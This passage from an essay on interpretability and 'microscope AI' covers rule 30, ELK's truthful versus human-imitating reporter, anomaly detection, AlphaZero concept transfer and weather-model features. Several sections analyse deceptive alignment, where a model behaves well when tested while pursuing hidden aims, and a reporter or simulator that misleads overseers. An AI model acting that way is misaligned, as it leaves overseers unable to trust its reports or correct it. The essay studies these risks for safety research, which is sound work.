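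Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour a related account by Daniel Wilkenfeld, in which understanding something means having a compressed description that can reproduce the observations or predict new ones. They add that compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. Rule 30 raises another problem, because the table and the starting row are a tiny description of a million cells, yet a person who has them can't foresee any distant cell. A measure of compression would have to count the time needed to unpack the description, as epiplexity does. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to make the link between compression and explanation precise. They measure an explanation by its faithfulness and complexity, and derive a condition under which rewriting a network in simpler parts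 guarantees a more concise explanation for people.

Zwirn suggests that understanding is partly the ability to run the process in one's head. Most readers can follow the three-step example above and see how the black cell arose. Nobody can do this for a thousand steps, and the feeling of understanding fades somewhere in between, even though the kind of explanation stays the same. A much faster mind could follow a thousand steps as easily as we follow three, and would lose track only on longer runs. If this is right, whether a trace helps a reader understand a prediction depends on the reader and on the trace's length, which nobody can reduce by much when the process is irreducible.

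### Wolfram's doubt about trained networks

So far the network's own workings have been simple, and only the system it simulates has been hard to summarise. Wolfram doubts that most trained networks are this simple. His evidence comes from rule arrays, grids of cells in which each position can follow a different automaton rule. In one experiment, every position used either rule 4 or rule 146, and the goal was a pattern that starts from one black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. A program repeatedly switched the rule at one random position and kept every change that did not make the result worse.

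The search succeeded, and each run produced a different solution. Most had no recognisable mechanism, and their complicated behaviour happened to stop at the right time. Wolfram could build a simple solution by hand by putting one instance of the second rule in the right place, but the search usually didn't find it. Because of these results, he doubts that trained networks have a general narrative explanation, though he allows that people may understand parts of them.

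The main reply is that researchers have recovered the algorithms of some networks, including the clock-arithmetic network and the 151 networks studied by Gross and colleagues. Those 151 started from different random weights and all arrived at the same method, unlike Wolfram's rule arrays. The tasks may explain the difference. Searching for a pattern that lasts 50 steps from one starting row doesn't favor a general method, whereas a network that has to find the largest of any four numbers must handle inputs it has never seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that success on new inputs would be a miracle if the network had not learned some of the structure of its subject.

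That argument supports the claim that structure exists, but not the claim that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the second claim explanatory optimism and treat it as a conjecture, without arguing for it. They acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of unreliable rules of thumb. Even in Gross and colleagues' very simple networks, the explanation did not cover some of the computation, which looked like noise.

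There may also be no efficient way to recover a network's original method from its finished weights in every case. Suppose two programs of the same size always give the same outputs but use different methods. Most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently tell which of the two a scrambled version came from. Ordinary training doesn't scramble networks on purpose, but a way of reading weights that worked in every case would have to work on scrambled networks too. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center plans to watch networks during training and record structure as it forms.

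Wolfram's doubt and the argument from simulation apply to opposite cases. The narrative explanation of a network that simulates rule 30 exactly is a single sentence saying that every layer applies the rule. The recovered algorithms therefore answer Wolfram's doubt, but they don't help explain why row 1,000 has a black cell at its centre.

### Asking a predictor for the truth

An overseer may only need to know whether something is true in the situation a model predicts, not why the model predicted it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes this problem. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictive model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence after which the diamond appears safe. But a thief could take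 the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. A good predictor would forecast the picture correctly, so it must in some sense have kept track of the theft, even though the diamond looks safe in the forecast video.

The overseer wants a true answer to "Is the diamond still there?" If the predictor simulates the vault atom by atom, its trace contains everything that happened to the diamond, but in terms of atoms, and the overseer lacks the read-out map discussed in the last section. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider training a second model, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. People would supply the correct answers for cases where they can tell what happened.

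Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates the predictor's state into human terms and answers truthfully. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. They agree whenever people judge correctly, which includes every training example with a correct label. They disagree when people are fooled, which is when the overseer needs the reporter. The truthful reporter may also be harder to learn, since translating from atoms to diamonds could take more computation than imitating a person. Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed many ways to favour the truthful reporter, and for each one they described a case where it could fail.

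Rerunning the prediction with different actions can help to some extent. The predictor takes the system's actions as input, so an overseer could use it to predict what the camera would show if a robot arm lifted and turned the diamond. This would expose a flat picture without anyone having to open the real vault. It would not expose a good replica, which would need a different test, and the overseer can't be sure of having thought of every test that matters. To look behind the picture directly, the overseer would have to add a second camera to the simulation, which requires knowing which arrangement of atoms makes a camera.

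The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid translation by using mechanistic anomaly detection. This method would find an explanation of why the forecast video normally shows a diamond, then use an algorithm to flag any case in which the video shows one for an unusual reason. Nobody would have to locate the diamond in the predictor's internal state.

It is hard to define "the same reason". It can't mean the same trace, because no two runs of a detailed simulation are identical. The two short rows of rule 30 show that the phrase is still ambiguous. Both end in black, and the same four starting cells are enough to guarantee this in both, which suggests a common reason. But the black cell in the middle made the difference in only one row, which suggests different reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the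 group has mostly set it aside while working on explaining why networks perform well at all.

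## What this means for microscope AI

Microscope AI is useful only if people can learn something from a model's internals that they can apply without running the model. A simulator of an irreducible process would offer little such knowledge beyond its rule. The models researchers have tried to learn from are less extreme, and what people can learn from them depends on which parts of their predictions come from summaries and which from simulation.

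Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a network may use different computations from those that produced its training data. A mechanism found inside a network is therefore only a hypothesis about the world, and it needs support from experiments or new data.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero both abstracts and simulates. Its network summarises chess positions that nobody could play out to the end, estimating which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Its search simulates the game by playing out moves and replies under the rules of chess, using the network's estimates to choose which lines to follow. People already know those rules, so anything new has to come from the network's summaries or from the lines of play that the search finds.

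McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. Their method works as follows:

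1. Take two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and find positions where they prefer different moves. (The gap was 75 points on the Elo rating scale, so the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one.)
2. For each position, compare the line of play that the search chose with lines that it considered and rejected.
3. Look for a set of weights, most of them zero, that gives the activations a higher weighted sum at every step of the chosen line than at the same step of the rejected ones. These weights represent a candidate concept. If the concept is something the player tries to prevent, the sum has to be lower instead.
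4. Keep the concept only if another network can learn it from examples.
5. Keep it only if AlphaZero's games express it better than human games do.

In the fourth step, the researchers used as the student a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training, which agreed with the finished network on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished network on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

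For the fifth step, they ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and tried to reconstruct each concept from the two sets of activations. The activations from AlphaZero's games were more varied. In one late layer, they covered 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The researchers rejected 27.1% of the remaining concepts because the activations from human games reconstructed them about as well. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both tests.

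Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
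|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, because it had so few participants and because the puzzles may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. The study had no comparison group that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which would have helped to test this second possibility. The student networks did learn more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones, so the evidence that these particular concepts are teachable is stronger for networks than for people.

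One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters learned. AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen directly. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual count (nine points for six), and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, but the grandmaster missed this way of using one.

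The grandmasters could apply such ideas on their own, so the study transferred insight, but not the search, which no person could carry out at AlphaZero's scale. Schut and colleagues deliberately excluded any strength that comes from computing power alone.

The ideas also seem to have been new to chess, since the grandmasters called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural". But the scores only measure agreement with AlphaZero, and the study did not test whether the grandmasters played better afterward.

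The study is also not a pure example of microscope AI. The researchers inspected AlphaZero's network to choose which examples of its play to show the grandmasters. The grandmasters studied that play, which is the network's output, and never saw the weights that represented a concept. The researchers could describe the concepts only roughly.

### Genomes and cells

Evo 2 is a model of DNA sequences from the Arc Institute. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by the head of Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports that the company could recover a species' place on the tree of life from Evo 2's activations.

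This looks like abstraction. Related species have similar DNA, so a model that can place a sequence on the tree has a compact summary that helps it predict the rest of the sequence. Simulating the process that produced the sequence would mean rerunning evolution from ancestors whose DNA nobody has. However, the result does not show that Evo 2 uses the tree to make predictions.

Biologists had already worked out the tree, which is how Goodfire could tell that the activations matched it. The essay treats such known facts as useful for testing interpretability methods, and it presents the discovery of new biological principles as a hope for the future.

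One discovery that Sharkey and colleagues list is a better example of new biology. Unfamiliar features of cell shape predict which proteins an immune cell produces. The network must have used a summary here too, because a cell's shape provides far too little information about its molecules to simulate them.

### Weather models

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, uses the current state of the atmosphere and its state six hours ago to predict its state six hours from now. A ten-day forecast chains 40 of these passes, so the model simulates the weather at the level of its grid, in six-hour steps. Within each pass, it could step through the hours in between, use learned patterns to jump ahead, or do some of both. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) argue in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* that GraphCast must rely on some simplified description of the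 atmosphere, because it is accurate yet needs far less computation than a physics-based model.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the middle of GraphCast's 16 layers found 4,096 features. One was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones. Compared with hand-labelled storm maps, it scored 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match. The best single unit of the network scored 0.01.

MacMillan and Ouellette then tested whether GraphCast uses this feature. They strengthened or weakened the feature by up to half throughout a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. Strengthening it made the forecast hurricane stronger and weakening it made the hurricane weaker, while the path stayed roughly the same. The largest increase made the storm grow without limit, but moderate changes kept the balance between wind and pressure that physics requires around a hurricane. These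 results are good evidence that the feature affects the forecast, but weaker evidence that it represents a hurricane as physicists understand it, because later layers may have corrected the altered activations.

MacMillan and Ouellette found that two of the features tracked the area of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic, as recorded by the US National Snow and Ice Data Center. GraphCast neither receives nor predicts the extent of the ice, so it may have inferred this from the weather, much as Lemos and colleagues' network inferred the masses of the planets. But the evidence is only a correlation, and sea ice varies with the seasons, so the features may only be tracking the time of year, which can be determined from the model's other inputs. The evidence would be stronger if the features also picked out years with unusually little ice.

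Other features were active at particular points of GraphCast's internal grid regardless of the weather, so they reflect the model rather than the atmosphere. A sparse autoencoder trained on a copy of GraphCast with random weights also produced features with daily and seasonal rhythms, because the weather data already has those rhythms.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, found that the features also depend on the autoencoder. They trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and compared the results with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. In each autoencoder, several features shared the information about a storm's position, strength and pressure, but the features that did so varied. The feature that best matched storm positions scored between 0.35 and 0.51, and in one autoencoder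 a different feature best matched the pressure around the storm. Because the overall pattern recurred, readers can trust it more than any individual feature.

Liu and colleagues tested only whether GraphCast's features match storms, not whether the model uses those features. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) warns that even if changing a feature improves a forecast, the feature may not act as the physical process named in its label.

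Liu and colleagues took the best position feature in each layer and compared it with where cyclones were at the time and where they were six hours later. In the first seven layers, the features matched the later positions no better than the current ones. From the eighth layer on, they matched the later positions better. So the information about a storm moves forward in time during a single pass. This would happen whether the network stepped through the six hours or jumped ahead partway through. Comparing each layer's feature with the storm's position after one, two or three hours could help distinguish these possibilities.

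In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) turned the activations after each layer of GraphCast back into weather maps, and did the same for two models with different designs, Aurora and ArchesWeather. In all three, the early layers mostly changed the large weather systems and later layers changed smaller details. This looks more like refining one forecast than stepping through time as a physics-based model does. But the researchers trained the conversion to turn each layer's activations into the form of the final ones, so the maps would not show the intermediate hours even if the network passed through them.

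According to Beylich and colleagues, the models may merely interpolate between situations in their training data, solve the known equations in an unfamiliar form, or contain a new representation of physics that scientists could learn from. The similarities between three different designs are encouraging, but none of these studies reports a new atmospheric process. Their features correspond to things that meteorologists already track, which is why outside records could confirm them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that few researchers have yet applied such methods to weather models.

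### Olah's curve

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, by Hubinger, describes Olah's conjecture about how legibility changes as models become more capable. The simplest models are easy to read. A linear regression, for example, is just a list of coefficients. Somewhat more capable networks are harder to read, and Olah thinks this is because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and so rely on confused ones. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper. Olah found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, more interpretable than AlexNet, a weaker predecessor. He expects this improvement to continue until models reach roughly human ability. Beyond that, their concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien, so legibility would fall again.

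Chess provides some evidence about the last part of Olah's curve. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%. The researchers interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. The deeper layers may instead discard concepts that have already been used, since the network only has to output a move. The study also compares layers within one network, whereas the curve compares networks of different ability.

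Humans may still be able to learn alien concepts. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study made progress with ideas that the researchers could not fully put into words. Hubinger suspects that legibility falls at the end of the curve only because the reader is an unaided human, and that an overseer with AI assistance might still understand the model.

Simulators present a different problem, because the curve measures how easy a network is to understand, not how much a person learns about its subject. A network that runs rule 30 is easy to understand, but reading it does not reveal distant rows. Better tools or a more capable overseer would not help, because the network is already fully understood.

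If more computing power lets a model replace its summaries with exact rules, the model could become easier to read but less useful for microscope AI. Someone who tracked only legibility would miss that loss.

### When inspection yields only a rule

After reading a rule out of a model, people still have to run something to find out what the rule leads to. If they run the model itself, the obvious choice, they are using it as an oracle and relying on its outputs, which is what Olah designed his proposal to avoid.

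A model may behave well whenever people test it while pursuing aims of its own, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, standard behaviour-based safety measures, such as training on human feedback and trying to provoke failures, do not reliably protect against it. Microscope AI avoids the problem as long as nobody acts on the model's outputs.

How much safety people give up depends on the model. GraphCast outputs temperatures, winds and pressures, and people can find its mistakes within days by comparing them with the real weather. A general model that predicts text could produce persuasive advice that nobody can check before acting on it.

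Researchers can sometimes avoid running the network. Anyone who has extracted rule 30's table can write a short program that applies it, and Lemos and colleagues could calculate orbits from the law they extracted. Such a program may need as many steps as the network, but people can read every line of it.

Inspection can also make the network itself safer to run. If someone has confirmed that each of its 1,000 layers applies rule 30 correctly, they know its answer will be right for every starting row. A legible simulator can therefore preserve some of the safety that microscope AI was meant to provide, even though people have to use its outputs.

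Both of these solutions require a complete and accurate reading of the network. Olah compares such a reading to decompiling a program, and he accepts that the resulting code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines. Sparse autoencoders fall well short because they leave part of the activations unexplained. The unexplained part might matter little for a weather forecast, but in a model that people suspect of deception, it could contain what they are worried about.

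### Running the model as an instrument

A simulator can be valuable for experiments even if its internals contain nothing we can read. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) examines whether AI weather models, such as the four it tests, could help to decide where to place new satellites and instruments. Partway through a 60-day forecast, the study gave each model perfect values for one quantity, such as wind, and checked whether its predictions of the other quantities improved, as they would in a model that respected the physics.

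In two of the models, the correction spread to other quantities even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed this mostly fails. The study presents this as confirmation of a 1969 prediction that had fallen out of favour. If that is correct, people learned something about the atmosphere without looking inside any of the networks. But the four models behaved very differently, so at least some of them must misrepresent the atmosphere. Scientists would need to see the effect with real observations before concluding that the two models that agree with the prediction are the right ones.

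Intervening on a network's internals can make it a more flexible tool. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that adjusting the cyclone feature could produce unlikely but physically plausible storms, without the large sets of forecasts that meteorologists usually run to find them. Interpretability used this way helps people operate the simulator without replacing it.

The loss of safety depends on what people do with the results. A researcher who takes a hypothesis from a simulated storm can test it on real storms without having to trust the model, but someone who evacuates a city because of the simulated storm has to trust it.

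There is also pressure to automate the work. *TianJi* (2026) presents a system in which agents based on a language model search the literature, propose hypotheses and test them with conventional, physics-based weather simulations. The agents decide which simulations to run and how to interpret the results. A programme that began with microscope AI could thus end up depending on the kind of system that Olah hoped people could do without.

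### Limiting computation so that the model must summarise

Developers could instead try to prevent the model from simulating. Finzi and colleagues' experiment with rule 54 suggests limiting the number of steps the model can perform in sequence rather than the total amount of arithmetic, because even their smallest networks could do more than enough arithmetic to simulate.

A developer might require a weather network like GraphCast to predict ten days ahead in a single pass of 16 layers, instead of the usual 40 passes totaling 640 layers. The network would have far fewer layers in which to simulate how the weather develops, so it would have to use whatever in the starting conditions still predicts the weather ten days later.

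This option preserves the main safety advantage, because people can inspect the limited model without using its predictions. The model's lower accuracy also matters less because nobody deploys it.

But forcing a model to summarise works only if a useful summary exists. When Finzi and colleagues trained networks on rule 30, the networks learned nothing. A summary may also be too crude to teach anyone much. A ten-day weather model could simply predict the average weather for the time of year, which meteorologists already know.

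Olah's curve suggests that networks with too little capacity rely on confused concepts, so a limit that rules out simulation may also make the summary hard to read. The model would need enough capacity to form clean concepts but too few steps to simulate the system. Separate limits on width and depth might achieve this, but no experiment has tested whether they produce concepts that people can learn.

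MacMillan and Ouellette suggest training networks with sparse connections, so that researchers can trace the computation more easily. That could help with confused concepts, but it would not stop a network from simulating, since the four units that are enough to apply rule 30 to a cell are already sparse.

Competition from agents is an obstacle too, since a deliberately limited model would be weaker than an ordinary one. Hubinger mentions that this might not matter if the largest group of AI developers had a strong lead over the next, because it might then be able to use microscopes for long enough to work out how to build agents safely.

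### Compressing the runs with a second model

The last option is to keep the simulator and train another model to summarise what it does. The simulator would generate many runs, including some from starting states that nobody has observed. The second model would receive the starting state and some quantity of interest at the end, but not the states in between. Researchers would then inspect the second model.

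Cranmer and colleagues took much the same approach when they extracted their dark matter formula from a network trained on simulations. The results from AlphaZero's student networks are also encouraging. After 50 rounds of training on a small set of positions that illustrated a concept, a student played similar positions as well as AlphaZero had after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of learning from its own games. Some of what AlphaZero had learned could therefore be taught with far less training than it took to discover.

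People still have to choose which quantity the second model predicts, and a poorly chosen quantity may have no summary. For rule 30, the only good choices may be averages that people can work out without a model. The second model may also be as hard to interpret as any other network. If people use its predictions without understanding how it makes them, they are using it as an oracle, just as they could have used the first model.

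The second model would also learn the simulator's mistakes. This was a smaller concern in the dark matter study because the simulator was conventional code based on known physics. A trained network could be wrong in ways nobody has noticed or, if deceptive, could produce misleading runs. Inspecting the second model would not reveal either problem, since a summary of false runs can still be clear.

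People can protect themselves by treating the summary as a hypothesis and testing it on real observations. That is much easier with a short formula than with a simulator, because anyone can apply the formula to new data without running either model.
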